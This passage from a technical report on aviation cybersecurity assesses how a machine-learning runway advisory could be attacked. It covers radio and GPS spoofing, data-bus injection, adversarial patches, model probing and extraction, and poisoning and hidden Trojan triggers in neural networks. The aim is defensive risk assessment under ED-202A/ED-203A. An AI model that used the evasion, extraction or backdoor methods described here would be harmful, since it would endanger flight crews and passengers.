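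Longo and colleagues call their findings compelling evidence that a cyberattack on TCAS has already taken place in flight. "Attack" is probably too strong if government testers caused the alerts by accident, and Cruz called them inadvertent, according to Fortune (2025). Whatever the intent, equipment on airliners in service accepted false replies, and some crews broke off their approaches. This makes it harder to defend CISA's view that the necessary conditions are unlikely outside a laboratory.

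A traffic advisory system linked to TCAS would have received the false aircraft's altitude, distance and direction. A camera on the system might have shown no aircraft there, which would have been independent evidence that the data was false. The designers would then have to decide what to tell the crew, because pilots must follow TCAS instructions immediately, even when a controller contradicts them. A report of no visible traffic could encourage a crew to ignore a genuine instruction about an aircraft the camera had missed.

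### Instrument landing signals

An instrument landing system transmits overlapping radio beams from beside the runway. The aircraft's receiver compares the strength of the tones in those beams to work out how far the aircraft is from the correct path. The receiver uses only relative strength, so the guidance has no data field that could hold an authentication code. The station also identifies itself in Morse code, which anyone can copy.

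AIA and ALPA consider the signals of older ground beacons fairly easy to spoof. Smith and colleagues tested how pilots respond to a false glide path in a simulator, and all 30 noticed it, but they did not test how hard it would be to transmit such a signal to a moving aircraft. The incidents in GAO's November post all concern satellite navigation, so the case for including false landing signals in an assessment rests on the design of the system more than on a record of attacks.

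A linked advisory system would receive the aircraft's deviation from the path. A deviation of zero normally means that the aircraft is on course, but an aircraft following a false signal would also receive a zero. A camera-based landing guidance system could expose the error by calculating its own path from the runway's appearance, provided the designers did not also use the radio deviation to correct the camera's result.

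Some airports have a newer landing aid, the Ground Based Augmentation System (GBAS), which sends aircraft corrections to their satellite positions. Interference at Newark in 2012 degraded a landing-approach system during testing, according to Bureaucracy Times. Because GBAS depends on satellite signals, it cannot independently check a satellite position as a conventional instrument landing system can.

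### ACARS and CPDLC text messages

ACARS carries flight plans, weather and airline messages. Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) carries clearances and requests as text, replacing some voice calls. In its September 2026 audit, GAO found that the text-message applications used by pilots and the FAA are vulnerable to interception and spoofing because of limits in their authentication, encryption and protocol design. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a clearance, which might delay flights or create a safety problem. The audit also gives an example of a spoofed message that could make a flight unsafe.

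These attacks are possible, but GAO's summary does not describe a case of anyone deceiving a crew this way. Senator Ron Wyden went further and called the technology "incredibly insecure", according to Claims Journal.

For version C of the runway advisory, a false clearance could be especially harmful because the assigned runway arrives by data link. Suppose the controller clears a flight to land on the left-hand runway and an attacker sends a message naming the right-hand one. The function would expect the right-hand runway and give no alert when the crew lined up with it. A crew that had acted on the same message would not notice the error either. A voice call to the controller would expose it, but the crew would need a reason to call. In version A, the pilot enters the runway by hand and may have heard it by voice, so a false text message would not necessarily reach the function.

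False weather or flight-plan data could reach the advisory indirectly through the flight management system. The crew, reviewing the data before loading it, would catch an absurd route but probably not a 15-knot wind error.

### Gaps in FAA monitoring

Designers cannot rely on the authorities to detect spoofing and warn the aircraft. GAO found that the FAA has no defined way to detect all such threats in real time and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key obstacle, although suitable monitoring tools exist.

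GAO also examined eight FAA systems that depend on radio. For seven of them, the FAA had relied on one general assessment rather than the individual risk assessments that federal rules require, according to Bureaucracy Times. A general assessment treats systems with different designs as equally exposed. GAO made nine recommendations, including a plan for stronger authentication of text messages, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all on the FAA's behalf.

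These gaps weaken the case Skaves and ASTM make for leaving threats to air traffic services out of an applicant's assessment. Until the FAA closes these gaps, a linked advisory should not depend on warnings from the ground to identify false signals.

### False data that starts on board

An attacker with access to an onboard data bus does not need to deceive a radio receiver. Trask and colleagues tested this on a bench that connected a flight simulator to a real ground proximity warning unit and cockpit display. The warning unit sent messages to the display over ARINC 429. The researchers assumed that the attacker had physical access to the wiring.

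Trask and colleagues simulated an approach to Washington's Dulles airport in heavy cloud. When the aircraft crossed a chosen line, a second transmitter replaced the genuine unit and repeated terrain warnings that the researchers had recorded. The display is designed to switch to its terrain page each time it receives a warning, so the pilot could no longer use the moving map. The only in-flight remedy they knew of was to restart the display twice, changing a setting in between.

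The terrain picture remained correct because it came over a different bus. The pilot would have seen accurate terrain, far below, alongside constant warnings of a collision with it. The attack removed useful information by exploiting the priority that the display gives to warnings, without giving the aircraft a false position or steering it. Version C of the runway advisory could have the same effect if its alerts took over a main display, whether an attacker or a fault in the function caused them.

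MIL-STD-1553 gives an attacker more freedom than ARINC 429 because all its units share one bus. In *AnoMili*, Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022) built two test benches from real hardware and carried out ten physical and logical attack scenarios. They assumed an attacker who could listen to the traffic, learn its patterns, act as the bus controller and send false messages at any time. The attacker might use a device plugged into a maintenance connector or one of the aircraft's own units. Software in a compromised unit could put another unit's address on its messages, whereas on ARINC 429 the attacker has to displace or control the genuine transmitter.

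The study's main purpose was to test protections, which detected or blocked nearly all the attacks. It shows that an attacker who has access can send false messages on real equipment, but it does not estimate how likely anyone is to get that access on an aircraft.

### From laboratory access to an airliner

The experiments differ in what they gave the attacker at the start.

| Experiment | What the researchers had | What an attacker would still need |
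|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues: false terrain warnings | Open access to the wiring between two units | Access to the aircraft or its supply chain, knowledge of the installation, and a device that inspectors would miss |
| Levy and colleagues: false bus commands | Control of a device on a military bus | A way onto that bus through a connector or a compromised unit |
| Longo and colleagues: false aircraft | Certified equipment in a shielded enclosure | A site near the flight path, a strong transmitter and accurate tracking of the target |

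The radio experiment needs the least access to the aircraft. Its missing steps are engineering problems, and the Washington alerts suggest that a ground transmitter can overcome them, perhaps by accident. Better radios do not make the missing steps in the bus experiments easier, such as getting past airport security or corrupting a supplier.

Trask and colleagues suggest that wireless devices on board could make remote access to a bus more likely, for instance through the seat-back entertainment system, but they did not demonstrate such a route. On an aircraft with separate passenger and control networks, an attacker would first have to cross that boundary and then take over a unit wired to transmit. An assessor should check the inventory for this path, but should not assume it exists just because the bench attack worked.

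Insiders can also get access more easily. A mechanic already has permission to open the avionics bay, and a supplier's employee may handle a unit months before anyone installs it. A bench setup represents their opportunity to tamper fairly realistically, but it does not reproduce the inspections and functional tests that might reveal the tampering.

### How the record can be clean while spoofing is routine

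In July 2026, GAO wrote that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, much as it had written about airliners' computer systems in October 2020. The 2026 statement is compatible with frequent navigation spoofing if "attack on avionics" means gaining access to onboard equipment or changing its software. Spoofing does neither. The satellite receiver works as its maker intended but calculates the wrong position from false signals.

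GAO does not apply this distinction consistently. In the July audit, it lists spoofed GPS location data among the possible results of cyber incidents, and in its November post it calls the Dallas interference an attack. An assessor who quotes the clean record should therefore say which events that record covers.

The record also depends on what people notice and report. A crew may report a navigation fault without knowing that someone caused it. A mechanic could mistake a tampered ARINC 429 bus for a faulty unit, and replacing the unit might remove the evidence. An absence of reports is therefore consistent with either no attacks or a small number that nobody recognised.

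Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* lists 290 incidents reported to CISA in 2020, 562 in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. These totals cover the wider aviation sector and are not counts of intrusions into flight systems. The large swings may reflect changes in reporting as much as changes in attacks.

Airliners have used buses without authentication for decades with no known case of tampering, so tampering is probably either difficult or unattractive. But few outside systems could reach the buses on those aircraft, so this record is weak evidence about the security of a new function with its own data link to the ground.

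### When a false value looks valid

Suppose version B is on an approach and a spoofed signal shifts its satellite position 180 metres sideways, so that it appears to be heading for the runway when it is actually heading for the taxiway beside it. The navigation unit sends the false position in an ordinary message, on time and marked as normal. The error checks of ARINC 429 or AFDX don't detect the false position because nobody has interfered with the bus.

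Cryptographic authentication between the two units would not help either. It would correctly show that the message came from the navigation unit and that nobody had changed it on the way, but the position was already false when the unit calculated it.

The false position may also lie well inside the model's tested range. Nearly all the approaches in the training data will have led to runways, so a false position on the runway's centreline could be more typical of that data than the true position above the taxiway. A monitor that looked for unusual positions might therefore have rejected the true one.

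The camera still shows a taxiway, and the conflict between image and position is the only sign that something is wrong. Version B can detect this conflict if the network reads the image without the position data. If a single network receives both inputs, and the position was accurate in every training example, the network may have learned to rely on the position whenever the image is hard to read. Tests on ordinary recorded flights would not reveal this reliance, because the position and the image nearly always agree in those recordings.

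## Identifying attacks on the machine-learning model

A neural network that relies on the position whenever the image is hard to read has a weakness separate from any in the satellite receiver. Attacks on a machine-learning model exploit such weaknesses or create them. An attacker may choose false data for its effect on a particular model, study the model to find such data, or tamper with the model before it reaches the aircraft.

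EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the Concept Paper discussed above, lists evasion, poisoning and "oracle" (probing) attacks, following ENISA's 2021 report. EASA expects the list to change as threats evolve, and warns that attackers can use these attacks to prepare for extraction, which means copying the model. The Aerospace Industries Association adds "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that stop the system from using the model.

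Across the three versions of the runway advisory, the data links affect each attack differently. Even without a data link, Version A is open to all of the attacks through its camera, its USB port and its developer's computers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What version B's receive-only links add | What version C's further links add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output | Position, heading and speed as further inputs to alter | The assigned runway as an input, and a path for wrong alerts to the main displays |
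| Probing | Tries chosen inputs and studies the answers | More inputs to vary | Answers that other units on the display bus can record |
| Extraction | Copies the model or trains an imitation | Little | Model files in transit |
| Poisoning | Alters training data or the training process | Recorded bus data, if the developer trains on it | Recorded clearances, if the developer trains on them |
| Hidden trigger | Makes the model fail only when a chosen pattern appears | Triggers made of bus values | Triggers in a clearance, and a remote route to the model file |

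### Evasion as a bounded change

Let x be a genuine input, y the correct answer and f the model. An evasion attack adds a change d so that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ κᵢ for every input value i

The bound κᵢ is the largest change the attacker can make to value i, or the largest they can make without anyone noticing. In an image, each value is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can't see a change of two steps on this scale, but a one-megapixel colour image has three million values, and the attacker can change all of them.

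Suppose a simplified model gives each image a score and warns the crew if the score is above zero. The image has three million values, and changing any one of them by one step moves the score by a millionth. An attacker who moves every value two steps in the harmful direction shifts the score by 6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.0035, roughly 1,700 times less. A model can therefore tolerate years of camera noise and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger.

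A printed or painted patch has a different kind of bound. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but cannot alter the rest of the image.

A bus delivers only a few numbers, so an attacker usually has to change each one more. Here the bound on each change has a physical unit, and the assessor can set it at the largest error that the input checks would accept. The message format also limits which changes are possible. In the latitude message with 185-metre steps, rounding would remove a 60-metre shift about two times in three and otherwise turn it into a full step.

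Developers can also try to prove that no change within a bound will cause an error. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes such a method for boxes drawn around a detected object and applies it to a toy runway detector. For one image in an approach, allowing a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed overlap between the detected and true runway to 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is about half of one step on the usual 255-step scale. The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. A low guarantee does not prove that an attack exists, because the calculation may be pessimistic, but it gives the developer little basis for claiming that the detector is robust.

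Chaining networks weakens the guarantee further. In one example, a two-stage landing system, one stage tolerated noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the other only 10⁻⁸, so the guarantee for the whole chain covered noise only up to 10⁻⁸. The smallest change an ordinary digital image can record is far larger than this on the same scale.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used similar proofs on a network that classifies objects on runways. The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This fits the arithmetic above, since noise can change each pixel separately while a brightness change shifts them all together. It also suggests that an attacker who can edit the digital image is more dangerous than one who can only change the lighting.

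### Collision avoidance with false numbers

The clearest recent test of evasion through numerical inputs is in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* by Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), who simulated delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. Once a second, a neural network in each drone used the GPS positions of that drone and up to five neighbours to choose whether to slow down, speed up or hold speed.

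With probability R at each step, a simulated attacker replaced the true values with false ones. The bounds were 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. To choose the false values, the attacker used V, a second network's estimate of how safely the flight would continue:

dᵢ = −κᵢ × sign(∂V/∂xᵢ)

The attacker changes each input value by the full bound, in whichever direction lowers the estimate. This takes a single calculation instead of a search, but the attacker needs access to the network's parameters, which researchers call white-box access.

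Zongo and colleagues counted a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other. With a network trained only on true data, there were almost no near collisions until the attacker was corrupting about 25% of its observations. At 95%, there were about 18 per simulated run. With a network that had also trained on corrupted data, near collisions remained rare until about 35% of observations were corrupted, and there were about five per run at 95%.

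These figures probably understate the threat from a patient spoofer. In the simulation, each second was either corrupted or clean, independently of the last. A real spoofer can first match the genuine signal and then draw the position away slowly enough for the movement to look plausible. Zongo and colleagues did not model this kind of attack and expect their training method to help less against it. Their drones also act directly on the network's output, so the results do not show whether a pilot would catch the error.

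Older experiments used prototypes of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one design, 45 small neural networks replaced a very large lookup table. Each network took five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to those numbers that would make a network choose a wrong option.

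| Values the attacker could change | Successful attempts | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 20 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 9 of 40 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 12 of 40 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 8 of 20 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 hours |

An attacker who controls more values should succeed at least as often, so the drop in the last row is probably due to the program running out of time. The successes in the table are therefore better read as a minimum. On a smaller collision avoidance network, 20 of 28 attempts succeeded, with average times between 4 and 41 seconds.

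An encounter between aircraft usually lasts a minute or two, so an attacker would have to work out most of the ACAS Xu attacks beforehand for a particular geometry and then bring that geometry about. The test also applied the same numerical limit, 5, to distances, angles and speeds, so it does not represent realistic sensor errors.

Not every wrong option is dangerous. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that ACAS Xu experts reviewed adversarial inputs found in one of the networks and judged them to be valid but minor cases, close to the border between two options. An assessor should therefore consider what the aircraft would do next, because a weak turn in place of a strong one may not change the outcome.

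Some errors need no false data (d = 0 in the formal definition). *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the aircraft had already cleared the path of an intruder about 17 kilometres away when the network advised a turn. The turn eventually took the aircraft back into the intruder's path and caused a near collision. The two aircraft were flying at about 68 and 652 knots, so this encounter would rarely happen by chance and few people could stage it, but an attacker could search for others that are easier to stage.

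### Runway and aircraft detection

Most experiments on runway images have been digital. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) applied seven standard attack methods to 2,221 synthetic and 103 real images of landing approaches. Their model, trained on both clean and attacked images, estimated six quantities, such as the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch. Under attack, its average error rose only from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real ones. They report that competing models lost much more accuracy. But they used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the result does not show how accurate the model would be against a new one.

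Work on aircraft detection has concentrated on overhead images. Two papers test patches on MAR20, a public set of aircraft images. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) reports a high success rate in hiding objects of different sizes from three versions of the YOLO detector. *Adversarial attacks against AI powered object detection* (2026) describes patches that make a later version, YOLOv8, miss some objects and detect others that are not there. An attacker might want either effect against a cockpit traffic detector. However, such a detector looks ahead at moving aircraft, often against the sky, so success on overhead images is weak evidence that the same patches would work against it.

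Earlier researchers tested some adversarial patches in the physical world. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), printed patches on scale-model aircraft remained effective against most targets at different angles and distances. *CBA* (2023) placed the patterns around the aircraft rather than on it, and reports success under changing light and viewing angles, even without access to the machine-learning model. These tests show that a patch can still work after being printed and photographed, although a scale model does not reproduce the haze and vibration of a real flight.

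The most useful full-scale measurements involve cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector whose parameters they knew. They compared a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with long printed strips around the car. Cameras filmed from a height of about 40 metres on a building and about 60 metres on a drone. The table of physical results is credited to an earlier publication, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

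In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch. On a real street, the roof patch worked better. It reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, whereas the strips left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. Movement made little difference to the roof patch's effect, but in a car park the patch left confidence at anywhere from 21% of normal in shade to 75% in one test in sunlight.

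Woo and Lee attribute the digital results mainly to the optimised pattern rather than to covering part of the scene. Their control test only partly supports this. The detector scored 56% on a standard accuracy measure without a patch, 20% with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% with the optimised pattern, so the random pattern alone accounted for about 70% of the drop. A security assessment should count both effects, because an attacker who can hide an object with any large sticker does not need to know the model.

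Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared each attack with a control, another applied pattern of the same size. They limited the design to colours their printer could reproduce, a size that would fit on the vehicle and detail a camera at altitude could resolve. The net attack success rate was no higher than 2.6% on any of the four detectors they tested. The attacks were more effective against some networks that label every pixel.

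The printed decal had a simulated success rate of 12.1%. The physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3%. The decal may therefore do nothing, or it may work as well as it did in simulation.

### From a laboratory image to an approach

The viewing angle on a runway approach makes an attack harder than it was in the car experiments. If a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about a metre at two nautical miles. The ground appears almost edge-on from a three-degree approach path, so a painted 20-metre square would be about 21 pixels wide but only one pixel tall at that distance. At 500 metres it would be about 150 pixels wide and eight tall, but an aircraft at 140 knots would reach it in seven seconds.

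A finely detailed pattern would therefore stay blurred until the advice came too late to matter much. Large, plain shapes are the greater concern. A false runway number on a taxiway only has to be as legible as a real one, and an attacker can paint it without knowing anything about the network.

Because the aircraft is moving, the attack also has to work across many successive images. A change computed for a single frame therefore fails, particularly if later software smooths the results, as in EASA's landing guidance example. But attackers can allow for motion. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes patches optimised for many positions in the image and intended to take full control of a camera-guided drone. It also recounts an experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues in which fixed patches, seen over a sequence of images, badly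 distorted a navigation system's estimate of the distance travelled, both in simulation and in the real world.

Checks outside the network make attacks even harder. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the consistency check used in satellite receivers so that it can reject faulty results from runway images. A patch that displaced one corner of the detected runway would probably make the results disagree. A convincing false runway could displace all the corners together, and the check might then accept it, just as a receiver can accept false satellite signals that agree with one another.

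Version B's receive-only links can make evasion harder if the network reads only the image and ordinary software compares the result with the position, because the attacker has to deceive both the network and the software. They can make it easier if one network receives all the inputs, because the attacker can alter whichever input has the most influence. The experiments support including evasion in the assessment of any camera-based advisory, but they do not show how often it would succeed on an airliner.

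The same checks make bypassing possible. An attacker who dazzles the camera, or sends version B an absurd position, could make the function switch itself off. The safety team graded a visible loss of advice as minor at most, but assumed that it would happen at random. An attacker could choose to cause it on an approach where other false data were leading the crew towards the taxiway.

### Probing and extraction

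Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters. Kashyap and colleagues concede that this knowledge is hard to obtain for a safety-critical system. An attacker who lacks it can probe the model instead.

An attacker who gets a numerical score from the model can vary one input at a time and record how the score changes. Version B reads four numbers from its buses (latitude, longitude, heading and speed), so the attacker can measure the local effect of each with five queries, one for the starting point and one for each change. Doing the same for a one-megapixel colour image would take about three million queries, or about 28 hours at 30 images a second.

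An attacker can learn from a model even if it outputs only "warning" or "no warning". Suppose version B warns at one position but gives no warning 180 metres to the side. By testing the midpoint and halving the interval each time, an attacker can locate the change in output to within a metre in eight queries.

None of this is practical in flight. Version B gives about two advisories an hour, so eight queries would take four flying hours, and the attacker would have to control the position on every approach. The attacker would more realistically work at a bench, with a unit bought second-hand or borrowed from a repair shop. They could put a screen in front of version A's camera and show it images for as long as necessary. Keeping version A off the aircraft's buses does not prevent this.

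An output link makes the model's answers easier to collect. Version C sends its alerts over a display bus, and a compromised unit that receives them can record every one without transmitting anything. An attacker would learn little from an alert alone, but a confidence value sent with each result would provide the numerical score that makes probing efficient. Designers who want to show pilots the model's uncertainty, as in EASA's landing guidance example, should consider who else can read it.

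An attacker who asks the model enough questions can use its answers to train an imitation and design attacks against that imitation. Evidence on whether such attacks also work on the original is mixed. *CBA* reports success without access to the target model, but the decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed using two known networks had almost no net effect on any detector. A copy of the actual model file removes this uncertainty. Aircraft with the same software version have the same parameters, so an attacker needs only one stolen file to design attacks against all of them. An eavesdropper on Version C's update link could capture that file if it is unencrypted.

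EASA therefore sees the harm from probing as going beyond lost intellectual property. The Aerospace Industries Association, which calls extraction a "model logic threat", similarly says that an attacker could reverse-engineer a deployed model to influence how its successors are trained.

### Poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning can reduce a model's overall accuracy, but developers would probably notice a large drop. A hidden trigger, also called a Trojan or backdoor, is much harder to notice.

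Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, demonstrated a Trojan attack on a network that recognises landing pads. They extracted more than 5,000 images from videos taken by their own drone and used 60% for training. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images (at least 900) and mislabelled them. The network then classified 96.4% of clean images correctly, but only 73.3% of images with the chessboard.

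An acceptance test on clean images would have measured only the first figure. But the trigger was weak. The network still gave the right answer on nearly three-quarters of the images that contained it, although the researchers had altered almost a third of the training set, far more than an intruder could expect to change unnoticed. They also report no result for an untampered network on the same chessboard images, so some of the errors may have occurred because the pattern covered part of the pad. They added the chessboards digitally and did not test them in flight, where distance and angle would limit a painted pattern as they do any other patch.

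A receive-only link would remove those limits, because a trigger can be a number as well as a picture. In version A, the attacker has to put the pattern in front of the camera. In version B, the trigger could be an unusual combination of position and speed, which a spoofed satellite signal might produce from the ground. In version C, the trigger could be the name of one runway in a clearance, so an ordinary message from the controller would set it off.

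### Flight recordings and model updates

Attackers may be able to poison the training data without breaking into the developer's computers. EASA wants applicants to protect the integrity of the data they record in service, and a developer will want to use these recordings to train the next release. Even if version B only receives data, a mechanic can download its recordings, so false data sent over the link can still reach the training set.

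The risk is greatest where software labels the recordings automatically. If it uses the recorded position to decide whether a picture shows a runway or a taxiway, a spoofed position produces a wrong label. If 1,000 of 100,000 recorded approaches had false positions, and all 1,000 came from one airport that contributed 2,000 approaches, half the labels for that airport could be wrong, although only 1% of all the recordings were affected. Spoofing aimed at someone else could contaminate the data this way, and an attacker with a transmitter near one airport could do it on purpose. The wrong labels would affect aircraft only with the next model release, perhaps long after the spoofing had stopped.

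Sharing the training among several organisations creates a related problem. In the scheme Li and colleagues tested, five participants each trained on their own 2,800 images and sent only the resulting changes to a central model. This keeps an airline's images private but prevents the developer from inspecting them. Each contribution is weighted by the number of images behind it, so one compromised participant would have a fifth of the influence on the central model.

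An attacker who can access the finished model file does not need the developer's training data. Ahmari and colleagues note that an attacker can insert a trigger into a model that has already been trained. The altered file can have the same size and format as the original, and a reviewer cannot tell what a few changed parameters among millions will do. With version A, an attacker has to tamper with the file before a mechanic loads it from the USB device. With version C, an attacker could also alter it remotely while it is being sent to the aircraft over the update link. A digital signature would reveal changes made after the manufacturer signed the file, but a model poisoned before signing would still pass the signature check.

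## Carrying out the security risk assessment: a runway advisory with three kinds of connection

Attacks on an advisory function range from paint on a taxiway to a model poisoned before its manufacturer signed it. No design can resist all of them equally well, so the assessor has to decide which attacks to protect against and how strong the protection must be. For large aircraft, ED-202A (DO-326A) sets out the usual process, and ED-203A (DO-356A) provides the methods for each step.

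EASA outlines the process in AMC 20-42. The assessor states the assumptions about the world outside the aircraft, identifies what needs protecting and how an attacker could reach it, and works out how an attack would affect safety. The assessor then rates how difficult each attack would be with the existing protections and compares that difficulty with the severity of the effect. If a risk is unacceptable, the designers add a protection and the assessor rates the attack again. They repeat this until every remaining risk is acceptable.

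### Current versions of the standards

EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), ED-202B, replaced ED-202A in October 2024, mainly to improve the guidance on assessing changes. EASA's AMC still names ED-202A. According to RTCA's *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Approved* (2025), EASA was revising the AMC to recognise ED-202B and a 2025 edition of ASTM's F3532, but had no release date. Papageorgiou's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (2026) still listed ED-202A as the recognised version in July 2026.

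EUROCAE published ED-203A in June 2018, and it is still current. The committee had been preparing a small amendment but dropped it for a full revision, ED-203B. An agenda from RTCA (2026) still listed that revision as work in progress in June. EUROCAE has also issued a report, ER-042, that answers common questions about using ED-202B with ED-203A. Applicants can use it to interpret the standards but probably not to show compliance. RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes 4 September 2025* (2025) record the FAA's position that it needs consensus standards for showing compliance and that reports "will not work".

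A European applicant in late 2026 should therefore plan around ED-202A and ED-203A, and ask EASA about using ED-202B for a modification. According to EUROCAE (2024), the revision was partly intended to define the minimum work needed when a change brings a security threat to a product certified without security requirements. Replacing version A of the runway advisory with version C on an older airliner would be such a change.

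### The plan, the perimeter and the assumptions

The applicant first writes a plan for the security aspects of certification, either as a separate document or as part of the general certification plan. The security plan describes the connections, the work the applicant will do and the evidence the authority will receive. ASTM encourages applicants to agree on a risk-scoring method with the authority early, which is sensible because using a different method after the design is finished could change the result.

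ED-202A provides for preliminary assessments of both the aircraft and the individual system, as Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) explain in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*. Most of the work for version A concerns the system, but the aircraft assessment matters much more for version C because the function can send messages to equipment that other companies designed.

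The inventory of interfaces defines the security perimeter. In version A, the perimeter surrounds the camera, computer and display. Each link that version B or C adds is another place where data can cross the perimeter. The main cockpit displays are outside version C's perimeter, but the assessor must still list them as assets because an attacker could reach them through the advisory.

Everything outside the perimeter belongs to the security environment, which the assessor describes through assumptions about people, organisations and other systems. In this example, the assessor assumes that the airline keeps the computer that writes model files to USB devices offline and in a locked office. Security can depend on an assumption like this as much as on equipment, but the manufacturer doesn't control whether it holds. Boeing told the committee in June 2025 that many assumptions about operators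 during development had not been validated, although work to correct this had begun. The applicant should therefore turn each assumption into an instruction that the airline can follow and an inspector can check.

### Threat conditions and assumed severity

The assessor takes the safety team's failure conditions and asks whether an attacker could cause each one, or something worse. The example assumes an airliner with two pilots who can see the runway on every approach where they use the function. It also assumes a controller is watching the approach.

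In all three versions, silence after a check serves as the "correct runway" message. This message is false if the aircraft is lined up with the wrong surface. A nuisance alert is the opposite error, a warning when the aircraft is lined up correctly.

| Threat condition | Versions | Assumed severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "correct runway" message | A, B, C | Major | The crew lose a warning but can still see the surface ahead |
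| One nuisance alert | A, B, C | Minor | The crew may abandon one good approach |
| Nuisance alerts on repeated approaches | A, B, C | Major | Extra workload and fuel use accumulate |
| Visible loss of advice | A, B, C | Minor | The crew fly as they would without the function |
| False messages that hide flight information on the main displays | C | Hazardous | The crew lose information they need to fly the aircraft |

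Repeated nuisance alerts might not appear in the safety team's list, because a random fault would seldom recur on each new approach, but an attacker could cause them deliberately. The hazardous grade for version C depends on the display design and would be lower if an alert could cover only a small reserved area. In the terrain-warning experiment by Trask and colleagues, false warnings took over a whole page, so the assessor needs the display manufacturer's data before choosing the lower grade.

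### From a threat condition to a threat scenario

A threat scenario describes how an attacker could cause a threat condition. Blecken and colleagues list its main parts as an origin, an attack path, the vulnerabilities the path uses, any security measures along it, and the resulting threat condition. ASTM requires at least one scenario for each threat condition.

For version B, the origin could be a person with a radio transmitter near the approach path. The attack path runs from the transmitter through the satellite receiver and position bus to the neural network. The receiver can't distinguish the false signals from real ones, and the network relies on the position when the image is hard to read. With no security measure on the path, the function gives no advisory while the aircraft approaches a taxiway.

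An assessor may have no intelligence about who would attack the aircraft or how. In that case, *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (Ministero della Difesa, 2020), a directive from Italy's military airworthiness authority, suggests starting with the unwanted effect and working backwards. For a false "correct runway" message in version C, the assessor would draw separate branches for the camera, position, map, model and clearance. If the clearances and model updates share a communications unit, that unit appears on both the clearance and model branches, and the assessor should add a scenario in which both branches fail together.

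### Rating the attacker's opportunity

The Italian authority uses probability levels for attacks but concedes that estimating them is not entirely correct mathematically, because an attacker chooses the time and method. ED-203A instead rates how difficult an attack would be. According to Pen Test Partners' *Pen testing avionics under ED-203A*, assessors consider how much the attacker must prepare, when the attack is possible, and what skill and tools it requires. The resulting protection score runs from 0 to 30, and the assessor must calculate every route an attacker could take from one unit to another.

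The scoring tables in ED-203A are not public. EUROCAE and RTCA sell the standards, and EUROCAE charges non-members €205 for ED-202B. **The tables of points and thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from ED-203A.** They use ED-203A's three factors and 30-point range, but an applicant could not use them to show compliance.

| Illustrative points | Preparation | Window of opportunity | Execution |
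|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public information is enough | From almost anywhere, at any time | A layperson with ordinary tools |
| 4 | Knowledge from trade documents or a second-hand unit | In one area or phase of flight | A skilled person with equipment on general sale |
| 7 | One company's confidential data | Inside a restricted area or computer system | An expert with purpose-built tools |
| 10 | Confidential data from several companies | In several restricted places | A team of experts with several purpose-built tools |

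Suppose an attacker paints a runway number on a taxiway to deceive version A. Anyone can find out what the number looks like, so preparation scores 0. Getting onto the airfield scores 7, and painting the number with ordinary tools scores 0, for a total of 7.

To alter version A's model file, an attacker could learn the format from a second-hand unit (4), get into the airline's locked office (7), and change the file with widely available software (4). The total is 15. If the airline connected the office computer to the internet, an attacker might reach it from anywhere, so the window score would fall from 7 to 0 and the total to 8, even though the aircraft had not changed.

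The false GPS signal for version B also scores 8. The signal format is public (0), the attacker has to be near the approach path at the right time (4), and the attack takes skill and commercially available equipment (4).

For an attack that needs two deceptions, the example uses the higher of the two deceptions' scores for each factor. This is cautious, because carrying out both deceptions at once is usually harder than carrying out either alone.

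### Comparing difficulty with severity

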